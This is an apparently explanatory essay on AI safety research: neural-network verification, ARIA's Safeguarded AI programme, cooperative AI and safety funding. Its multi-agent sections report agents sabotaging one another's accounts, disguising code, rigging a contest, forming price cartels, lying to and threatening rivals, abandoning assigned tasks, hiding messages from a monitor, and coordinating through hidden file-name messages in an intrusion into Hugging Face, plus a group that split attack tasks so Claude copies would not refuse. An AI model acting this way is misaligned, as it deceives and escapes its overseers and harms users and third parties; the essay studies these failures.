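Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and more than 3,600 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each problem, a tool had a limited time to prove that a network met a specification or find an input for which it did not.

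| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone's flight is stable |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Versions of a sentence with the same meaning get the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice meets ten rules |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all of the pixels |

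The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Entrants and other researchers proposed the problems and usually chose ones that a good tool had some chance of settling, so the score makes verification look closer to complete than it is. The largest network accounted for only 18 problems, so a tool could score 94% without proving anything about it. That network dates from the 2022 contest, and the maximum size hasn't grown since; *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists the same range of sizes.

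The vision transformers are the most similar to a language model, since both are built around attention, which lets a network relate the parts of an input to one another. To make verification possible, their designers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They label only about 60% of small colour photographs correctly, far fewer than an ordinary network does. An open language model with 27 billion parameters is more than 350,000 times as large as these transformers.

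Progress has also been slow on networks trained for verification. One of the contest's new problem sets uses what its proposer calls state-of-the-art classifiers. On small colour photographs with ε = 8/255, the best of them provably labels 35.5% of pictures correctly, compared with the 32% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 57%, so a company that wanted provable robustness would have to accept frequent errors even without an attack.

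Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so a property that has been proved can still narrowly fail when the program runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

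### No formula for harm

A verifier that could handle any network instantly would remove the obstacle of scale, but a user would still have to give it a formula.

Robustness to small changes became the standard property partly because it avoids this difficulty. The rule *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) requires a network to give the same answer for two nearly identical pictures, so nobody has to define a stop sign. Requirements such as "do not help anyone build a weapon" can't be reduced to a comparison like this, because whether a text breaks them depends on what it means and what a reader could do with it.

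The contest's sentence classifiers show how far formal verification has progressed on language. One classifier detects questions about whether a chatbot is human, which matters because some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers collect many rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

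The box can leave out a rewording that nobody thought of, and it contains many points that correspond to no sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even a perfect proof would show only that the classifier recognises the question, not that the chatbot then answers it honestly.

Letting a second model define harm would make the specification precise, but any proof would inherit that model's blind spots.

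### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple published with colleagues in May 2024, proposes specifying what happens in the world instead of what a model outputs. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The paper groups its approach with earlier proposals by Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and by Russell and Tegmark, who had put verification on the 2015 list of research priorities.

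Dalrymple was by then running a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research. In its founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification. Slightly simplified, it is

P(some person *v* is harmed if the AI acts, and *v* is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, cables and demand. "Harmed" might mean that a patient's hospital loses power for more than ten minutes. The verifier would have to show that the probability of harm stays below one in 10,000 under every starting condition in the model.

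The formula is precise except for harm, which somebody still has to define in terms of the model. If the model leaves out the engineers who repair the cables, the system can electrocute them and still meet the specification. People could also dispute the choice to compare the system's behaviour with doing nothing. A controller that could easily prevent a blackout but doesn't would pass, because the same people would have been harmed without it.

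Andrew Dickson made a broader case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols and that chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof that a new molecule is harmless to people would concern a rough approximation of the human body. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson also pointed out that a buyer can check a proof about a program on their own copy, whereas a proof about a physical device depends on an inspection to show that the device matches its description. He doubted that progress in AI would remove these limits soon enough to help.

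Dalrymple's thesis already contained partial answers. It limits early applications to systems that scientists understand and can predict reasonably well, and that are difficult mainly because of how many parts they have. Its world models can leave some quantities unspecified, and the proof covers all their possible values, so modellers needn't claim to know more than they do. People audit the models, and while the system runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If something unexpected happens, a simpler backup controller can take over.

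These answers work well for an electricity grid. They help much less with the threats that first drew people to the idea, such as a highly capable system that designs a pathogen or manipulates its overseers, because there is no reliable model of the relevant biology or psychology. ARIA has since acknowledged the problem of matching proofs to devices, and its later plans include research on how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in question.

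### How ARIA changed course

The original thesis began with a familiar weakness of testing, which shows little about inputs nobody has tried. Dalrymple wanted a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof that it met a specification. People and AI models would first work together to write the specification and a world model. Developers would then train a system for the task, another AI model would search for the proof, and a small, trusted program would check it.

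Each of the programme's three technical areas was meant to refute a common objection. One aimed to show that experts without mathematical training could specify safety for real systems, another to train a provably safe controller that outperformed ordinary ones, and the third to get an organisation to use such a controller in practice. ARIA set aside £59 million in all, including £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning.

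An argument about competition between countries and companies lay behind this. Dalrymple calculated that, in a simplified game, they might all agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They would do so only if the path to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than about 5% of the profit from unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals for the £18 million. In November 2025, close to the deadline, it cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen nobody. He mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer,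 who suggested stopping at once.

ARIA then cut back the work on applications. It let existing projects finish, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains, but dropped the planned second round. The plan had allowed for the possibility that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, in which case gatekeepers could have offered a safer way to use it. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped the round because it concluded that events had ruled out this possibility.

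Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of proof | AI systems that control physical processes | Software first, then hardware and control systems |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a dedicated team | General-purpose models from AI companies, with the £18 million moved to tools |
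| Early applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| Route to lower risk | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack |

Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now wants an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and that lets people audit the results. It also set aside £20 million for teams that build verified security software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team would receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. By October 2026 the agency was funding eight such projects. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

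Dalrymple said that ARIA still believed in the original vision, but the programme no longer depends on anyone proving that a powerful AI system is safe. The change was sensible, since a gatekeeper can't reduce the risk from models that companies have already released without one. It also means the best-funded attempt to realise Guaranteed Safe AI has put off its hardest part.

### Proofs written by AI

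Software verification had always worked for small programs but was too expensive for large ones. Researchers spent about 27 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, which is roughly 340 lines per person per year. In a programme that the defence agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, verified flight software withstood expert attackers, even on a manned helicopter, but few companies could afford to do the same.

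AI is removing much of the work of formal verification. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), Ammann cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 the organisation that develops Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, had a general-purpose AI translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. The translation came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

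Proof search suits AI unusually well because a small program checks every step and rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use proof tasks for training, since a model can cheat a set of test cases more easily than a proof that covers all cases. Such training would make models better at writing correct software, and presumably more capable in general.

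AI can now also write verifiers for neural networks. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, by having Anthropic's Claude write the code over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The winning tool, which builds on many years of published research, settled 3,164. Vibecheck shows how easy verification expertise has become to obtain, but it didn't extend the range of networks that anyone can verify. Better search makes many proofs easier to find without changing the result that some networks are hard for every known method.

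AI also doesn't remove the need to decide what to prove. The zlib property fits on one line: decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*. That property alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. People notice at once that it doesn't require files to get smaller, because they know what compression is for. They could easily miss a similar gap in a 50-page specification that an AI system drafted for a hospital network. Ammann expects human effort to shift towards auditing specifications and assumptions, and describes getting them right for real systems as "genuinely hard".

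This progress answers Dickson only in part. If his doubts extended to proofs about software, he underestimated how useful AI would soon be. But in software the symbols that a proof reasons about are the thing itself, since a file is a string of numbers. Proofs about biology need rules that are still missing, and better proof search doesn't supply them.

### Is verified software verified AI?

A proof about a program that an AI system wrote applies only to the program, not to the system. The model may have failed a hundred times before writing a version that passed, and it may write something dangerous later. A verified program can also serve a bad purpose. A proof about a tool for spying on a neighbour, for example, would show only that the tool works as specified.

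Such work can still belong to AI safety because it has a clear theory of impact. AI models now find flaws in old and carefully checked software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. When flaws are fixed one at a time, attackers can exploit each one until its fix is installed, and hospitals and power companies are often slow to install fixes. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. If operators of critical systems install the verified software, attackers with AI tools will have fewer ways in. Installation is the weakest step, because operators have to replace something that already works.

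Software that confines AI agents is more closely connected with accidents. A company might run an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other people's files. Engineers can specify and verify the sandbox without understanding the billions of numbers inside the model, so neither obstacle to verifying networks applies in full. The proof would hold however capable or badly motivated the agent was, provided that the hardware and the other assumptions were sound. But it would cover only the escape routes the engineers had described, and the agent might still persuade an employee to copy a file for it.

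ARIA's funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent group of attackers tests what they have built. If the proofs are correct, the attackers will have to look for what the specifications left out.

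## How far has cooperative AI entered safety work?

Cooperative AI is mainly about what happens when AI agents that obey different people interact. Even a proof that an agent always obeys its user would not show this. When the field got its name in 2020, researchers studied these interactions mostly in theory and in simple games. AI companies now run agents in teams, and some of those agents have cooperated in ways that nobody wanted.

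### Two loyal agents

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, trade data for different companies. Each agent can cooperate by sending good data or defect by sending junk. The table gives the value to A's company first and to B's company second. Game theorists call such a game a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A's company gets 5 from defecting instead of 3. If B defects, A's company gets 1 from defecting instead of 0. A loyal agent therefore defects whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each company ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither agent has disobeyed or malfunctioned, so making them more loyal would not help.

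Repeating the game can help. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ, known as the discount factor, that the agents will meet again. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

while one that defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. At δ = 0.3, defection is worth more, by 5.4 to 4.3.

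Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under this threat, cooperation ends for good if one agent sends junk by accident. Two agents that always defect also have no reason to change, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

### The same threat keeps prices high

If the two agents instead set prices for rival petrol stations, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other station. With the same numbers, the threat of a permanent price war keeps both prices high once δ reaches 0.5, and drivers, who are not players in the game, pay the high prices.

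Cooperative AI's main internal difficulty is that an agent that is better at building trust or noticing broken promises is also a better member of a cartel. Simple software may already have learned to collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Economists found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition.

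Collusion between models could also undermine some safety methods. Developers often have one model check another's work, which protects people only if the two don't collude.

### From board games to a research agenda

Game theorists had studied cooperation for decades, and computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s. But the best-known successes of multi-agent learning came in chess, Go, poker and other games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These two-player games are easier to work with, because a theoretically optimal strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, since a strategy such as driving on the left works only if everyone else follows it too.

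Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argued that this emphasis was a mistake. They pointed out that most possible two-player games contain some common interest. Using keywords as a rough guide, they also found that when machine-learning papers cited multi-agent research, 10 to 15% of the citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe worked on AI governance at Oxford.

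The group divided the abilities needed for cooperation into four:

- **Understanding** covers other agents' beliefs, aims and abilities. A self-driving car should notice that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- **Communication** includes explaining to the cars behind why one has stopped.
- **Commitment** means making promises that others can believe. A driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars past if they could credibly promise not to take it.
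- **Institutions** are the rules and norms that make cooperation easier, such as a charge for using busy roads.

AI agents might have their greatest advantage over people in making commitments, because they can be written as programs that read one another. Suppose each company in the data trade submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. A company that switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, so cooperation is stable even in a single round. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. The cooperation is fragile, because one different character in the code would end it. Nobody can yet identify a commitment by reading the billions of numbers in a language model, either.

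Dafoe and colleagues distinguished cooperative AI from alignment, which they described as a "vertical" problem between a person and a machine that should serve that person. Cooperative AI dealt mainly with "horizontal" problems between parties whose preferences all count. They took those preferences as given and asked how the parties could do better together. They placed cooperative AI alongside AI safety rather than within it, recommending that cooperation be added to a list of worthwhile aims for AI research that already included safety, interpretability and robustness.

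Another group of researchers did start from a concern about large-scale harm. Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, published an agenda in 2020 on conflict between very powerful AI systems, and Critch and Krueger's ARCHES appeared the same year. Clifton contributed to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which drew on the work of both groups.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

A commentary in *Nature* announced a charity for the new field, the Cooperative AI Foundation, in May 2021. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures, made a founding commitment of $15 million. The prospective trustees were Dafoe, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind and Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, joined the board later.

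The field therefore had contacts at the top of AI companies from the beginning, but its early money went to basic theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first major grant, of $500,000, to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Swiss funder added $3 million. The laboratory aimed to develop a game theory for advanced AI agents, which can do things that the people in older theories could not, such as show each other their source code.

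### What Melting Pot measured

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented a set of tests from DeepMind for whether agents that had learned to get along with one another could also get along with agents they had not met in training.

The researchers built 21 small video games for two to sixteen players. In one, called Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if a river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns the cleaner nothing. A group of agents first practised a game among themselves. Then they put some of these agents into the same game with unfamiliar bots, which might, for example, clean only when others were cleaning. Varying the bots produced about 85 test scenarios.

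Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their own reward and others, which they called prosocial, to maximise the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them in several games. But in the game Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. Neither approach worked in every game, and the researchers concluded that agents would have to adapt to the other agents around them.

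Melting Pot's main score was the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots. An agent could therefore score well by exploiting the bots, so Melting Pot tests social skill more than cooperation. The researchers also proposed measuring the bots' rewards, and the prosocial agents usually did better on that measure.

The games were also unlike the products AI companies sold. The agents saw coloured squares, moved around a map and had no language. Methods that worked in the games did not carry over easily. Four years later, Hammond and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to apply techniques for teaching agents to reward one another's cooperation to language models in any significant way.

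### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 report shifted the emphasis from the skills agents need to the ways groups of agents fail. Hammond, the foundation's research director, and colleagues sorted the failures by the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate. They illustrated each type of failure with experiments, including some of their own.

| Failure | When it occurs | Experiment | Result |
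|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions | Two models make way for an ambulance, one trained on American driving rules and one on Indian rules | They blocked it in 31 of 40 runs, against 2 of 40 without this training |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Copies of a language model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution | The best of 15 models preserved the resource in 54% of runs |
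| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them not to | One model hides a message to another in ordinary text while a third watches | GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time |

"Conflict" here has a broader meaning than usual. It includes the case where the two loyal agents get 1 each when they could have had 3, even if neither intends to harm the other.

The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use. In the driving test, for instance, the researchers caused the problem by training the two models on opposite rules. All the models are also old by now. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, but thought conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests or hiding a message.

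### Should the alignment of single systems come first?

Few people deny that groups of AI agents can fail, but people disagree about how much of the danger would remain if each agent reliably did what its user wanted.

One argument for starting with single systems is that an agent that ignores its user can't keep a promise on that user's behalf. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe the single-agent problem as simpler and still far from solved. Another argument, which Paul Christiano made in the discussion of Critch's ratings, is that if people could align individual AI systems, they would have some obvious ways to deal with many of them. Companies and governments could use aligned AI as they now use employees, and agents that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is a long-standing problem that societies already address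 with contracts, courts and treaties.

Critch and Krueger warned in ARCHES that solving the problem first for one user and one system could be dangerous, because it could lead companies to deploy powerful AI sooner, in a world unprepared for many such systems acting at once. Critch nevertheless rated multi-agent learning low, so someone can take this risk seriously without endorsing the field's usual methods.

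Existing institutions may also be too slow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that these institutions assume oversight at human speed. A court can punish a cartel after an investigation that lasts years, but agents can form one in minutes, break it up and form another. Agents also enter a market with no reputation to lose, which removes much of strangers' incentive to be honest.

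Another argument is that a group of AI systems can be unsafe even when each one is safe on its own. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group had Claude split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and passed these to other copies of Claude, so that no copy saw enough to refuse. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is a good one. Making each copy stricter would help only partly, because many of the tasks really were harmless on their own.

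The case for working on single systems first is strongest if there will be time to adapt institutions afterwards. This case was easier to make in 2020, when few AI agents were in use, than it is now.

### Turf wars and price floors

Companies have a practical reason to use teams of agents. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. Much of the difference came from the team's freedom to choose where to search. In the parts of the software that both groups searched, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. But the two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible would use both.

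Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. It asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

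The company ran this 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a victory by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. This gives some support to people who expect better models to solve much of the problem. But Anthropic concluded that coordination doesn't follow naturally from intelligence or the alignment of individual agents. It also noted that its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

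In several runs the Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up the jobs their users had given them, although no user had agreed to be bound by the contest.

In a market, the agents got along too well. Anthropic had between three and eight of them sell the same product, each for its own profit and with the same costs. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the textbook version of this game, *n* sellers share a profit *P* equally while the price is high. One that undercuts the rest takes all of *P* once, and after that nobody earns anything. Keeping the price high pays if

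(*P*/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *P*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight, so theory suggests that larger cartels are harder to sustain. The agents didn't seem to have difficulty, matching one another's public prices to the penny even when they couldn't communicate. This is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price, because rivals with identical products also match prices when they compete.

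### Playing against a copy

All the agents in these experiments were versions of Claude. Some decision theorists think that copies should find cooperation easier. Suppose an agent in the data trade thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will make the same choice. It then expects a reward of 3*p* if it cooperates and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* if it defects. Cooperation looks better once *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71, even in a single round. Other theorists object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting adds to the agent's own reward whatever the copy does.

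In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each kept sending requests to get its own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. People in the same position would probably have tried a wider range of approaches, and some might have waited.

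Anthropic expects agents to be less uniform in real use, where they will have different instructions and come from different companies. But millions of people use the same few models, so one agent's mistake could still appear in many places at once.

### Cooperation that nobody asked for

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved too much cooperation between AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating beforehand. According to Anderson, they shared methods of attack and left messages for one another in file names on an internal system. One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared this message board without realising what it was, and the agents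 later set it up again.

In a milder case, the AI Security Institute found during testing that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs.

These incidents don't settle the dispute about priorities. Anderson thinks the OpenAI agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so aligning each agent better might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests. But the group made matters worse by giving agents a reason to continue and the means to succeed.

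METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented a less overt form of the same behaviour. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their chance of completing a task to benefit the group. This would count as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also means the agents failed to do what their user assigned.

Money and research have followed the change. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $1 million for work on large populations of agents with different owners. The call covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, systems for identity and reputation, and oversight. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, now supports both this field and formal verification.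 In November the safety organisation Apart Research held a research weekend on "swarm alignment".

Pre-release testing of models has changed less. In August, Anderson counted only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards: some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

That second test shows how hard it is to train for the right amount of cooperation. In it, Claude lied to competitors, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to stop other agents from taking advantage of Claude. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. OpenAI had the opposite problem. It believes its agents joined the attack partly because training them to work under other agents' direction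 had taught them to defer.

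## Does funding create the connection or follow it?

Cooperative AI received a $15 million commitment within a year of getting its name. Interpretability, which AI companies use far more, developed inside those companies with little help from grants. This is some evidence against the idea that research programmes become part of AI safety through grants. A fair test needs figures for all four programmes, but the public records are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

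### A genealogy of the field

An online genealogy of AI safety, released in July 2026, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as new organisations, publications and grants. For each event, it gives the year, the people or organisation involved, the research direction, any sum of money and a primary source. Its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events per year is a poor measure of how active the field was, and the figures for money and papers are more useful.

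The genealogy itemises 79 grants totalling $763.6 million. Private donors account for about $415 million, governments for $339 million and companies for $9 million. Until 2020 nearly all the money came from donors. Large government sums appear from 2023, and the largest are about $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from ARIA and $36.5 million from Canada. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around then.

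That conclusion is doubtful. Several of the government figures are budgets announced in advance, and Canada's covers five years. Philanthropy has also grown faster than the genealogy suggests. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide to donors. That is more than all the government money in the genealogy.

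The database described in *Announcing Trace* contains more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion and shows how much the genealogy leaves out. However, Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are guesses.

### The factor of 37

The genealogy's most surprising finding is that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would lead one to expect. The compiler counted papers whose titles or abstracts mention terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" or "sparse autoencoder". There were 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The comparison with money uses the formula

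factor = *P* / (*A* × *M*)

where *P* is the number of papers on a topic, *M* is its grant money in dollars, and *A* is the average number of papers per dollar across the field. A factor of 1 means that a topic has as many papers as an average topic with the same grants. Interpretability has $1.04 million in grants and a factor of 36.9, so it would have needed 36.9 × $1.04 million, or about $38.4 million, to come out as average.

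*P* includes every paper, whoever paid for it, but *M* includes only grants, so a paper by Anthropic's staff raises *P* and adds nothing to *M*. The genealogy leaves out company payrolls, which could easily close the gap. If a company employed 25 interpretability researchers at $500,000 each a year, including their computing, it would spend $37.5 million in three years.

The compiler also kept venture capital apart from grants because investors expect a return. This makes sense in a record of charity, but grants alone are a misleading measure of whether a field is short of money. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in a single round. Adding that round to the grants reduces the factor from 37 to about 0.75, which would make interpretability slightly better funded than average.

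| Money counted for interpretability | Amount | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The genealogy's grants | $1.04 million | 36.9 |
| Ten grants in Open Philanthropy's records instead | $6.56 million | 5.9 |
| The genealogy's grants and Goodfire's round | $51.04 million | 0.75 |
| The same, with all venture capital added to the field's average | $51.04 million | 1.05 |

The first three rows use the same average *A*. The last row adds all five venture rounds in the genealogy, worth $268.5 million, to the $680 million in grants that the compiler could assign to a topic. This lowers the average number of papers per dollar and puts interpretability almost exactly at the average. The finding that research has far outpaced funding therefore holds only for grants.

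### Small grants for interpretability

The genealogy's total of $1.04 million for the whole programme is too low, even as a count of grants. Open Philanthropy gave more than twice that, $2.64 million, to the research group EleutherAI for interpretability work led by Nora Belrose. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University got about $1.73 million in three grants. Open Philanthropy made the largest of these for research on interpreting large language models. According to Open Philanthropy, Harvard got $1 million, partly to study whether language models form internal models of their users. With several smaller awards, the ten grants come to $6.56 million.

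Open Philanthropy's grants with known dates fall between November 2022 and September 2024, well after the Circuits papers had set out the mechanistic approach, so Open Philanthropy didn't create the programme. The main funders were AI companies, which wanted work on their own models in return. In the clearest case of funding coming before the connection, the funder was a company. Anthropic paid its interpretability researchers for about four years before their findings appeared in a pre-release audit of a model.

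Grants contributed to the connection mainly by supporting people whom companies later hired. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research, and Nanda later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Another $72,062 paid for a position for Sam Marks in Bau's laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Marks later joined Anthropic and was first author of its paper on the auditing game.

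The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, funded independent work on sparse autoencoders. Linch, writing for the fund, believed Anthropic later hired some of the recipients. A senior safety researcher who read a draft objected that Anthropic's own work on the method was much more valuable. Both may be right, because a grant can be a good way to find a researcher even if the research it pays for has little influence.

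Counting grants by topic misses much of this. Open Philanthropy credits mentorship programmes it funds with training people who now work on interpretability, but those grants would count as field-building, the largest item in the genealogy at $326.1 million. The research organisation FAR.AI distributes money from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to academics and independent researchers. One project listed in its *Grantmaking* tries to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs, which is close to interpretability whatever the original grant was called.

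Open Philanthropy's spending also fell for a time while adoption grew. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that its technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The fall was probably smaller, because some 2024 grants were not yet on the website. Many awards also last two or three years, so researchers were still spending earlier money. Even with few new grants, Anthropic brought interpretability into its audits in 2025.

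More recent funding has a narrower purpose. *Funding*, a directory of safety grants, lists a 2026 pilot in which the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences offers $300,000 to $1 million for new interpretability methods that detect and reduce deception in language models. Anthropic had been working on this use of interpretability for some time.

### Military and academic money for robustness

The defence agency DARPA was one of the main funders of adversarial robustness. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), it invited proposals for a four-year programme on defences against deceptive inputs. DARPA described the subject as already "a rapidly proliferating field", with dozens of published attacks and defences. More than five years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had found the first almost invisible changes to images that could deceive a model.

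DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to compare those defences. To keep the comparison impartial, it did not let the same organisation build defences and run the evaluation. It required teams to work on still images and on either audio or video. It did not require work on written text, which chatbot users would later use in their attacks.

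DARPA required teams to rely on published attacks and did not let them develop new ones, a rule that looks unwise in hindsight. Teams could still run existing attacks against a new defence, but Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is a poor substitute for having a skilled attacker study the defence.

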